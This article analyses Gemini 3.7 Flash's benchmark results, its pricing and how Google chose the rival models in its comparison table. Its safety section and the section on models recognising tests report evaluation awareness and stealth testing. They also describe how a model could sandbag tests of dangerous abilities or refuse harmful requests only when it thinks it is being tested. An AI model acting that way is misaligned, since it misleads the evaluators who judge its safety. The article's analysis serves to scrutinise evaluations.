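| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Very hard command-line tasks | 5.4% | 14.9% | 9.5 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 78.0% | 85.8% | 7.8 | 35% |
| BioMysteryBench, human-solvable | Analyzes biological data | 80.6% | 87.1% | 6.5 | 34% |
| LABBench2 | Helps with biology research | 76.1% | 82.1% | 6.0 | 25% |
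| GDM-MRCR v2 | Finds passages in long texts | 91.8% | 97.0% | 5.2 | 63% |
| HLE-Verified | Answers expert exam questions | 51.2% | 53.6% | 2.4 | 5% |
| BioMysteryBench, human-difficult | Analyzes biological data | 41.2% | 43.5% | 2.3 | 4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Does professional projects | 24.2% | 26.3% | 2.1 | 3% |
| LVBench | Answers questions about long videos | 84.2% | 85.4% | 1.2 | 8% |
| CharXiv, no tools | Answers questions about charts | 85.2% | 84.5% | −0.7 | −5% |
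| CharXiv, with tools | Answers questions about charts | 89.4% | 88.7% | −0.7 | −7% |

The last column shows the share of Gemini 3.6 Flash's gap to 100% that Gemini 3.7 Flash closed, since a model that already scores 92% can't gain 14 points.

### Terminal work

A terminal is a window in which people control a computer by typing commands. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) lists compiling code, training models and tracing failures as typical terminal work. Each Terminal-Bench task has a container, a human-checked solution, and tests for the agent's result.

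Suppose the container holds a web server that won't start, and the agent has to fix it. It might read the error log, find that a settings file points to a missing folder, correct the path and restart the server. The tests then request a page from the server. If the page doesn't arrive, the agent fails, even if it diagnosed the problem correctly.

Version 2.1 is a corrected edition of version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has the same number, 3.7 Flash solved about 76 of them, compared with 69 for 3.6 Flash. The August gain was clearly larger than the July release's 1.8 points, but there isn't much room left for improvement on this test.

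Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves far more room for improvement. According to the Terminal-Bench team, the best models solve about 34% of its 74 tasks. These can require anything from a database or a circuit design to a formal proof or a musical score. Version 3.0 also separates models that score about the same on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1, almost the same as 3.6 Flash, but its 21.1% on version 3.0 was about four times 3.6 Flash's score.

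On version 3.0, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 4 of 74 tasks (5.4%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 11 (14.9%). The score nearly tripled, but the new model still failed 63 tasks. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes because the old model solved so few tasks. If 3.6 Flash had solved six instead of four, the score would not have doubled. By the unpaired formula used for DeepSWE, the gain is 1.9 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

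### Computer use

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, describes 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial through an old reimbursement portal, picking the right amount out of messy receipts, and looking for evidence of the order in email and bank accounts. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the task also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

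The benchmark includes a simulated user who answers questions in such cases, so unlike AutomationBench, it can reward a model for asking. The total score doesn't show whether asking questions contributed to the gain.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average and, like those in AutomationBench, can be scored with or without partial credit. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

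Google DeepMind doesn't specify in the 3.7 Flash card which OSWorld 2.0 score it used. It was almost certainly the partial score, since 47.9% would otherwise be more than twice the June record. Tabbit also notes that Google labels the OSWorld 2.0 results as partial scores in its September table, which includes 3.7 Flash.

On that reading, and ignoring the checkpoints' different weights, 3.7 Flash passed about 13 of 27 checkpoints in an average task, up from 9. It probably completed fewer than one task in five, because Opus 4.8 had a higher partial score and completed only about one in five. An agent can earn most of the credit by entering every receipt correctly, even if it never submits the claim and the employee isn't reimbursed.

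### Science and expert knowledge

In BioMysteryBench, an agent has to work out labels that were removed from real biological data, such as where a sample came from. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* presents it as a test of creative solutions to messy research problems. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says up to five experts tried each problem. A problem is "human-solvable" if at least one of them succeeded and "human-difficult" if none did.

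3.7 Flash gained 6.5 points on the human-solvable problems but only 2.3 on the others. Results on the harder set are also less repeatable, so the 2.3-point gain could easily be luck. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports that many of the correct answers on that set come from problems a model solves only once or twice in five attempts.

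Vals AI counts a task as failed if a biology content filter blocks it. If Google did the same, a change in the filters could also raise or lower the score without any change in the model's understanding of biology.

*LABBench2* (2026) has more than 1,900 tasks, including searching the literature, finding faults in lab protocols and planning experiments. If Google ran all of them, the 6.0-point gain is about 4.6 standard errors, which makes it the best-established improvement in the table above.

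HLE-Verified is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged 668 questions correct as written, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repairs matter because models lose points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. The eight models they tested scored 7–10 points higher on average after the cleanup.

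3.7 Flash gained only 2.4 points over 3.6 Flash on HLE-Verified, but Google Cloud lists a gain from 37.4% to 45.7% on the original exam. The gain should be larger on HLE-Verified, because wrong answer keys in the original should hide some of a model's improvement. The 37.4% for 3.6 Flash seems to be the outlier. It is 13.8 points below that model's HLE-Verified score, while the difference for 3.7 Flash is 7.9 points, which is in the usual range. Google Cloud may have used a run of 3.6 Flash with less reasoning, since it also lists a lower Terminal-Bench 2.1 score for that model than the model card does. The 2.4-point gain is probably the better measure of the improvement.

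### Charts, videos and long texts

The two CharXiv results are the only scores in Google's table that fell. Both dropped by 0.7 points, or seven questions in a thousand. On a test of a thousand questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so there is no good evidence that 3.7 Flash reads charts worse or better than 3.6 Flash. Tools raised both models' scores by the same 4.2 points, which is a little surprising because Google promoted 3.7 Flash for its tool use. The score on LVBench, the video test, rose by 1.2 points.

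GDM-MRCR v2 tests retrieval from long texts. In the version Google used, a conversation contains eight similar passages, such as eight poems about rain, and the model must reproduce a particular one. The score rose from 91.8% to 97.0%, which closed 63% of the gap to 100%, by far the largest share in the table.

That score is an average for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what the model accepts. In July, Google DeepMind also published a result at a million tokens, where 3.6 Flash scored 54.0%, about double the 26.6% of 3.5 Flash. The 3.7 Flash card has no million-token result, so someone who wants to load a whole archive can't tell from it whether the new version is better at the lengths where the old one was weak.

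### Did the gains come from better tool use?

Gemini 3.7 Flash seems to have improved at work that takes many steps with tools and changed little elsewhere. This fits its results on DeepSWE, AutomationBench, OSWorld 2.0 and both versions of Terminal-Bench, as well as the small changes on exam questions, charts and video.

Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 2.1 points over Gemini 3.6 Flash on Agents' Last Exam. A model that had become much better with tools should have gained more, because agents need both typed commands and graphical programs for the exam. More than 250 experts helped build it, contributing projects they had already completed at work. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race.

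There are two plausible explanations. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, examined the failures of an older agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, which they attribute mostly to a lack of professional knowledge. Agents often wrote an improvised script instead of using the software a specialist would choose. More careful tool use doesn't help much with these failures.

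The result could also be due to chance. On the public set of 152 tasks, the gain is about three tasks, or 2 points, with a standard error of about 5 points. The true gain could be from −8 to 12 points, so this result is only weak evidence against the tool-use reading.

GDP.pdf is a bigger problem for it, because 3.7 Flash gained 12 points there without any tools. The long-text test doesn't involve tools either.

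It might be more accurate to say that 3.7 Flash improved most when it had to find and keep track of information it was given, such as footnotes in a PDF, the routing policy in an AutomationBench email or the conventions of a code repository. It improved much less when it had to rely on what it already knew, as on HLE-Verified and perhaps Agents' Last Exam. That would make sense, since both models have the same knowledge cutoff. But it hardly changed on charts and videos, which are also given to it, so the limit there may be how well it sees. This pattern deserves only modest confidence, because it is easy to find one in a dozen noisy scores after the fact.

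### Safety results

Google DeepMind concluded in the same model card that 3.7 Flash performs similarly to 3.6 Flash on safety. In automated tests of its content policies, 3.7 Flash did 1.17 points worse on text, 0.48 points better across several languages, and the same on images. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points, and the tone of refusals got slightly worse. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

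These figures show changes but not starting values. An increase of 1.17 percentage points is minor if 20% of answers broke the rules before, but it more than doubles the rate if only 1% did.

The card also covers more serious dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the April edition added *tracked capability levels*, which trigger an assessment before a risk becomes critical. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached two alert thresholds, which serve as early warnings, but no tracked or critical level.

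One alert was for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts tried to get dangerous information from the model, and it helped them modestly more than the web did. Some obtained "accurate and actionable information across the full harm journey" in both scenarios tested. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

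This is hard to reconcile with the card's explanation for the tracked level in the same domain, that the model lacks the "actionable depth" to complete such a journey. The two assessments may have used different scenarios, or the explanation may describe what the model does without an expert's guidance.

The other alert was for cyberattacks, and earlier Gemini 3 models had reached it too. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for manipulating people and for automating AI research.

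None of this shows that 3.7 Flash is more dangerous than 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests on 3.6 Flash but otherwise relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) in turn relies on the 3.7 Flash assessment, on the grounds that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in these domains.

According to the mid-August model card, a separate, fuller Frontier Safety Framework report would "be published shortly", and the September version links to it. At launch, outsiders had only the summary, which omits the test scores, the number of experts and the threshold values. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the same four kinds of risk and an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

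### When the model knows it is a test

Google DeepMind also found that 3.7 Flash can recognize a test environment. It did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of this awareness and about as well on tests of stealth, but it could not bypass the test's restrictions.

A model that recognizes a benchmark may behave differently than it does at work. In a coding test, it might check its patch against more unusual cases than it would for a real customer, so its score would overstate its everyday reliability. It could also hold back and score too low, which matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score suggests the model is safer. Content-safety scores could be too high, because a model might refuse harmful requests only when it suspects it is being tested.

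But a model can notice a test without acting on it, and Google DeepMind doesn't report that 3.7 Flash behaved differently when it noticed one. Recognizing DeepSWE as a test also doesn't enable a model to solve its tasks. Google DeepMind compared the new model's awareness with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than 3.6 Flash, so the finding can't explain the gains over 3.6 Flash without further evidence.

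A direct check would be to give the model pairs of equivalent tasks, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary request, and compare its success rates on the two kinds. Google DeepMind doesn't report such a comparison in the card.

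## Comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and other mid-priced models

Google's table for Gemini 3.7 Flash includes three other mid-priced models available in August 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Sonnet 5 on most of the tests they share, was roughly level with Terra, and cost less per token than either. But all three rivals did better on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations.

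### Scores and prices

These are Google DeepMind's August figures for the headline tests and those with the closest scores. A dash means Google gave no score.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.75 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| Price per million output tokens | $3.75 | $10.00 | $12.00 | $4.25 |
| Intelligence Index | 56 | 55 | 57 | 57 |
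| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 54.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6% | 42.7% | 41.3% | — |
| Code Arena | 1588 Elo | 1541 Elo | 1523 Elo | 1535 Elo |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 80.4% | 87.4% | 82.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 20.8% | — |
| AutomationBench | 30.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% | — |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1525 Elo | 1598 Elo | 1578 Elo | 1628 Elo |
| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
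| Harvey LAB-AA | 90.7% | 90.1% | 85.2% | — |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 47.9% | — | 50.2% | — |
| Agents' Last Exam | 26.3% | 33.3% | 28.0% | — |
| HLE-Verified | 53.6% | 31.0% | 51.1% | — |

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original Humanity's Last Exam among them.

When software copies Google's table from the web, scores can shift one column to the left in rows with an empty "Notes" cell, so copied columns are worth checking. Such a shift would put Terra's 69.6% on DeepSWE in Sonnet 5's column.

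OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their pricing plans shortly before the launch. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Terra's prices of $2.50 for input and $15 for output by 20%. On 10 August, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, cancelling a rise to $3 and $15 planned for September, according to the change notes in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

At these list prices, an agent run that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs about $1.13 with 3.7 Flash, $1.68 with Muse Spark, $3.00 with Sonnet 5 and $3.20 with Terra. Real bills differ because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Gemini's price included a temporary 50% discount, and Muse Spark would be cheaper than Gemini at its standard rate.

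### Counting the wins

In the text of its announcement, Google compares 3.7 Flash only with 3.6 Flash. The comparison with rivals is in the table, and SiliconANGLE reported it as a lead over comparable Anthropic and OpenAI models on nine benchmarks. That count is correct. 3.7 Flash is ahead of both Sonnet 5 and Terra on these:

- FrontierCode 1.1 Main
- Code Arena
- AutomationBench
- Harvey LAB-AA
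- GDP.pdf
- LVBench
- GDM-MRCR v2
- HLE-Verified
- LABBench2

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both have scores in 19 of the table's 20 rows, and 3.7 Flash leads in 16 of them. It leads GPT-5.6 Terra in only 10 of the 19 rows where both have scores. It leads Muse Spark in four of six.

Another outlet's count of 11 out of 18 probably comes from counting tests instead of rows. CharXiv and BioMysteryBench take up two rows each, so the 20 rows cover 18 tests. A generous count could add these two tests to the nine, making 11. On CharXiv with tools, 3.7 Flash beats Sonnet 5 by 0.4 points, and Terra has no score. On BioMysteryBench, 3.7 Flash beats only Terra on the human-solvable problems and only Sonnet 5 on the human-difficult ones.

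These totals are not a good measure of which model is better. A lead of 0.3 points counts as much as one of 20, and some tests count twice because they are also part of the Intelligence Index. The totals also depend on which tests Google included. Five more tests of office documents could have turned the narrow majority over Terra into a minority.

### Clear leads and narrow ones

3.7 Flash's most convincing lead is on AutomationBench, where it completed about 200 of the 657 private tasks, compared with about 155 for Terra and 70 for Sonnet 5. Its 6.8-point lead over Terra is about 2.8 standard errors, and its lead over Sonnet 5 is about nine. In an outside test, Artificial Analysis also ranked 3.7 Flash first on its partial-credit version of the benchmark, with 62.7%, ahead of Kimi K3 at 53% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.2%. Sol is OpenAI's flagship in that family and costs $5 for input and $30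 for output.

Gemini 3.7 Flash also has a fairly solid lead on Code Arena. It is 47 points above Sonnet 5, 53 above Muse Spark and 65 above Terra, so voters should prefer its web apps in 57% to 59% of comparisons with these models. Its leads are large on LVBench, a long-video test, where it scored 85.4% to Terra's 78.9% and Sonnet 5's 68.5%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are practically tied on FrontierCode. Gemini's 0.9-point lead over Sonnet 5 equals less than one full-credit task out of 100, and the standard error of the difference could be as large as 7 points. Its 2.3-point lead over Terra is also well within the noise. SiliconANGLE correctly reported that 3.7 Flash came first on FrontierCode, but any of the three could easily have come first in a second run.

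The lead over Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is even smaller, at a fraction of one task out of 74.

GDP.pdf is between these extremes. 3.7 Flash correctly answered 6 more of the 100 questions than Sonnet 5 and about 9 more than Terra. These leads are about 0.9 and 1.5 standard errors if the results aren't paired by question. They are probably real, but 100 questions are too few to be confident.

On Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test, 3.7 Flash met 90.7% of the criteria and Sonnet 5 met 90.1%. A gap this small says little about which model would write more usable documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 has results on a related set of more than 1,200 of Harvey's tasks, scored in two ways:

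| | Share of criteria met | Documents that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 8.0% |

The older model met slightly more of the criteria but produced fewer complete documents, so the order of two close models can depend on the scoring rule. Harvey also tested Sonnet 5 on private tasks, where it met 91.2% of the criteria but only 5.8% of its documents met all of them. If 3.7 Flash's mistakes were spread out similarly, it too would have produced very few faultless documents at 90.7%.

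### Where the rivals are ahead

Terra beats 3.7 Flash on three of the four software tests that don't depend on votes. It leads by 4.3 points on DeepSWE (about five tasks), 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (one or two tasks) and 5.9 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 (about four tasks). Each difference is smaller than its standard error, and 3.7 Flash is slightly ahead on FrontierCode. The two models are probably about equally good at programming, with Terra perhaps a little better at long tasks.

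Gemini 3.7 Flash does worse against these models on GDPval-AA. By the Elo formula, the test's AI judges should prefer Terra's work to 3.7 Flash's in 58% of comparisons, Sonnet 5's in 60% and Muse Spark's in 64%. Muse Spark leads 3.7 Flash by 103 points, the same amount that 3.7 Flash gained over 3.6 Flash.

Gemini 3.7 Flash also trails Sonnet 5 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long projects, though Google's table doesn't show this loss. 3.7 Flash scored 1132, while Anthropic reported a rating of 1393 for Sonnet 5 in June. Ratings shift as new models join, but rarely by hundreds of points. The 261-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 82% for Sonnet 5.

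Sonnet 5 does very well on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase but very badly on AutomationBench, although all three test office work. One wrong figure can ruin an otherwise good result on AutomationBench, while a thorough, well-presented document can score well on the other two even if it has flaws. 3.7 Flash may be relatively good at work where every figure must be right and relatively weak at producing thorough, well-presented documents.

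Another possible reason is that Sonnet 5 works for longer. Anthropic notes that it averaged 183 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, compared with 55 for Claude Opus 4.8, and that its runs on GDPval-AA were also unusually long. Extra turns let a model check and polish a report, but they also cost money, so part of Sonnet 5's lead in quality may disappear when a company compares results for the same budget.

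On Agents' Last Exam, Sonnet 5 leads 3.7 Flash by 7 points and Terra leads it by 1.7. Terra also leads on OSWorld 2.0 and on the human-difficult problems in BioMysteryBench, where it scored 49.4% to 3.7 Flash's 43.5%.

### Checking the rivals' scores

A company has little reason to find the settings that suit a competitor's model best, so the next table compares Google's figures for competitors' models with those the competitors published themselves, on tests where both are available. The figures for Sonnet 5 are from Anthropic's system card, those for Terra from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and those for Muse Spark 1.2 from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, which also covers the older version.

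| Model and test | Google's table | Maker's own figure | Reasoning effort given by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 80.4% | Extra high |
| Sonnet 5, CharXiv without tools | 77.0% | 77.0% | Maximum |
| Sonnet 5, CharXiv with tools | 88.3% | 88.3% | Maximum |
| Sonnet 5, AutomationBench | 10.7% | 13.5% | Maximum |
| Sonnet 5, GDPval-AA v2 | 1598 | 1618 | Maximum |
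| Terra, DeepSWE v1.1 | 69.6% | 69.6% | Not stated |
| Terra, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.4% | 87.4% | Not stated |
| Terra, OSWorld 2.0 | 50.2% | 50.2% | Not stated |
| Terra, GDP.pdf | 24.7% | 24.7% | Not stated |
| Terra, AutomationBench | 23.6% | 15.2% | Not stated |
| Terra, GDPval-AA v2 | 1578 | 1593 | Not stated |
| Terra, Agents' Last Exam | 28.0% | 50.4% | Not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.2, DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.9% | 55.0% | Extra high |
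| Muse Spark 1.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.9% | 82.9% | Extra high |
| Muse Spark 1.2, GDPval-AA v2 | 1628 | 1615 | Extra high |

Most of Google's figures for rival models match or nearly match those published by the models' makers, so Google seems to have copied many of them. In May, Google DeepMind described this as its usual practice and said it used rivals' maximum reasoning settings where it could. Nothing here suggests that Google understated its rivals' scores across the board.

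GDPval-AA ratings change over time because Artificial Analysis, which runs the test for every model, recalculates them as new models are added. Sonnet 5 had 1618 points in mid-June, 1607 in Google's July table and 1598 in August, though the model did not change. A gap of 10 or 20 points between figures from different months is therefore not meaningful, but all three rivals lead 3.7 Flash by more than that.

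Terra's two reported scores on Agents' Last Exam differ for another reason. Google labels its 28.0% a pass rate, which counts only tasks that pass, while OpenAI's 50.4% is probably an average that includes partial credit. Comparing OpenAI's figure with Gemini's 26.3% would make Terra look almost twice as good, but its lead in pass rate is only 1.7 points.

The AutomationBench figures are harder to reconcile. Google's figure is 8.4 points higher than OpenAI's for Terra and 2.8 points lower than Anthropic's for Sonnet 5. Anthropic took its figure from Zapier's leaderboard of private tasks, the same set that Google names. Zapier may have changed the tasks or the grading between June and August, or the organizations may have used different effort settings. A change to the test is more likely because Gemini 3.5 Flash also has two scores, 14.5% in the tables from Anthropic and OpenAI and 13.4%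 in Google's August chart. Gemini 3.7 Flash leads whichever figures are used, since none of those for Sonnet 5 or Terra is close to its 30.4%.

Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.2 scores 38.2% on AutomationBench, which would put it ahead of 3.7 Flash. But the same page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 46.7%, while OpenAI reported 18.1% for Sol in July. Meta must have used a different version of the test or a different scoring rule, so its figure doesn't show that Muse Spark would have won in Google's table.

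Google leaves Muse Spark's OSWorld 2.0 score blank, but Meta lists it at 47.6% with partial credit and 17.9% for fully completed tasks. 3.7 Flash's score of 47.9% is almost certainly also with partial credit, so the two models are practically tied. Meta also lists Sol at 62.7% with partial credit, close to OpenAI's figure of 62.6%. OpenAI therefore seems to have used partial credit too, so the comparison between 3.7 Flash and Terra on this test is fair.

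### Scores that depend on the setup

Some matching figures still come from different harnesses. In July, Google DeepMind labeled its Terminal-Bench 2.1 row "Terminus-2 harness" and listed Sonnet 5 at 80.4%, but Anthropic got that score with mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic had avoided Terminus 2 because runs there timed out 2.7 times as often. Sonnet 5 might well have scored lower in Terminus 2, so the mismatch probably doesn't exaggerate Gemini's lead.

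The choice of harness matters more for Muse Spark. CometAPI, a service that sells access to many companies' models, gives Meta's launch figure on DeepSWE as 59.3% with Muse Code, Meta's own coding agent, which is 4.4 points higher than in Google's table. DataNorth warned in *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* that the model would probably do worse in a generic harness, because Meta had trained it together with Muse Code. For someone who plans to use Muse Code, the relevant comparison is therefore 59.3% with Gemini's 65.3%, which reduces 3.7 Flash's lead from about 10 points to 6.

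On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google used Meta's 82.9%. In an independent run, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) found 80%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's largest lead over Sonnet 5 in Google's table is also one of the least trustworthy. On HLE-Verified, 3.7 Flash scored 53.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 31.0%. But Anthropic reports 43.2% for Sonnet 5 without tools on the original Humanity's Last Exam. Sonnet 5's 12-point drop is surprising because other models scored higher on the verified edition than on the original. On the original exam, Google Cloud reports 45.7% for 3.7 Flash, only 2.5 points above Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 5.

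One possible cause is the one-hour limit on a single request through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic says some questions took Sonnet 5 longer than that, so outsiders can't reproduce the 43.2% through the API. If Google tested Sonnet 5 that way, requests for the hardest questions may have timed out before it answered. Google may also have used less reasoning effort, or safety filters may have blocked some of the chemistry and biology questions. 3.7 Flash could still be better at this exam, but probably not by 22.6 points.

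Google's own long-text test, GDM-MRCR v2, shows how much such results can vary. Google reported a score of 71.6% for Sonnet 5 in July and 81.5% three weeks later, in August, for the same text lengths, and didn't explain the change in either model card. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, which puts it 25.4 points ahead of Sonnet 5's July score and 15.5 points ahead of its August score.

### From Luna to Terra

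Google's choice of rivals also affects how good 3.7 Flash looks. OpenAI sold three GPT-5.6 models, with Sol at the top, Terra in the middle and Luna as the cheapest. In July, Google compared 3.6 Flash with Luna, which scored 67% on DeepSWE and 1584 on GDPval-AA, both higher than 3.7 Flash's scores. In the August table, Google replaced Luna with Terra.

Between the two releases, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut to Luna's price on 30 July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cut came only three weeks after the models' launch, and that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

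| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.75 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $3.75 | $1.20 | $12.00 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1525 Elo | 1584 Elo | 1578 Elo |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 47.9% | 45.6% | 50.2% |
| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 22.7% | 24.7% |
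| CharXiv without tools | 84.5% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 97.0% | 74.8% | 93.5% |

Google may have removed Luna to hide a cheaper model that beats its own. With Terra and Sonnet 5 as the main rivals, 3.7 Flash has the lowest price in the table and competitive scores. Luna has about the same DeepSWE score as 3.7 Flash at less than a third of the price. This comparison matters to the customers Google wants, because OpenAI also recommends Luna for high-volume work with tools and many steps.

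Lack of time doesn't explain Luna's omission. Google already had several of Luna's scores from July, and OpenAI had published others. Google also updated its table with Terra's 30 July price and stopped calling Sonnet 5's price temporary, reflecting a change Anthropic had made only three days before the launch. Rivals didn't need a full set of scores to be included either, since Muse Spark had only six.

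But Google probably didn't replace Luna with Terra to win more rows, because 3.7 Flash beats Luna on five of the seven tests above and Terra on only two. Terra is also stronger overall. It scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index that OpenAI quoted in July, compared with 51.2 for Luna, and in August it was one point above 3.7 Flash.

There are also good reasons to see Terra as the natural counterpart to 3.7 Flash. Both are the middle models of their families, with Luna below Terra and Flash-Lite below Flash. At Gemini's standard price of $1.50 and $7.50, Terra costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as 3.7 Flash, while 3.7 Flash costs more than six times as much as Luna. The temporary discount made 3.7 Flash about equally distant in price from Terra and Luna.

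Adding Terra was sensible, but Google could have kept Luna too. Terra is the better test of whether 3.7 Flash can match a model of similar ability, but Luna is the better test of its value. Luna's price gave anyone buying a model for long coding tasks in August good reason to try it first. The case for Gemini was much stronger for documents, long texts or web apps, though neither of Google's cards included a Code Arena score for Luna.

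### Other models Google could have included

Google also replaced SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 with Muse Spark 1.2. Keeping Grok would barely have weakened Gemini's standing in the comparison. In July, Google listed Grok 4.5 at 54% on DeepSWE and 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both below 3.7 Flash's scores. Its GDPval-AA score of 1535 was only 10 points above 3.7 Flash's. The newer Grok 4.6 was a closer rival, scoring 65.9% on DeepSWE according to LLM Reference, but that result dates from the day before Google's launch.

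The table has no Chinese models, although some had results similar to 3.7 Flash's on office work. Artificial Analysis compared 3.7 Flash's score of 1525 on GDPval-AA with 1506 for GLM-5.2 and 1558 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had updated at the end of July. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 53 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 52, a few points below 3.7 Flash at high thinking and about level with it at medium.

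Luna was also missing from Google's September comparison table for the next Flash release. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* lists four outside models in that table: Sonnet 5 and the larger Opus 5 from Anthropic, and Terra and Sol from OpenAI. By then Google was comparing Flash with its competitors' more expensive models as well as their mid-priced ones.

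## How Google ran and chose the tests

Google chose the tests and rival models in its table and decided how to run the tests. The choice of tests and the way Google ran them both affect how large the gains over 3.6 Flash look. Google also published its August figures in several places, and the figures differ.

### Three sets of figures

Scores for both models appear in Google's announcement, in Google DeepMind's model card and in Google Cloud's guide for developers:

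| Test | Where | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Announcement | 49.0% | 65.3% | 16.3 points |
| DeepSWE | Model card | 48.6% | 65.3% | 16.7 points |
| DeepSWE | Developer guide | 49.0% | 63.7% | 14.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Model card | 78.0% | 85.8% | 7.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Developer guide | 73.0% | 85.1% | 12.1 points |
| Code Arena | Announcement and model card | 1538 | 1588 | 50 Elo |
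| Code Arena | Developer guide | 1532 | 1592 | 60 Elo |

The developer guide has the smallest gain on DeepSWE and the largest on the other two tests, so Google Cloud didn't simply use more flattering numbers.

It hardly matters which page is used for DeepSWE, because the reported gains differ by at most two points, much less than the uncertainty from having only 113 tasks. On Code Arena, a 50-point gain gives an expected win rate of 57%, and a 60-point gain gives 59%. The difference matters more on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the test has 89 tasks, the new model solved about seven more than the old one according to the card and about eleven more according to the guide.

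### Rounding, dates and repeated runs

The August announcement gives 3.6 Flash a DeepSWE score of 49.0%, while the model card gives the more exact 48.6%. The difference comes from rounding. Datacurve's leaderboard shows whole percentages, and Google DeepMind listed the model at 49% in July. The announcement's figure is probably that number with a decimal place added.

Chance could explain the difference between 3.7 Flash's scores of 65.3% and 63.7%, but rounding could not. If Google attempted each task four times, as Datacurve does, the scores correspond to 295 and 288 successes in 452 attempts. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by seven successes.

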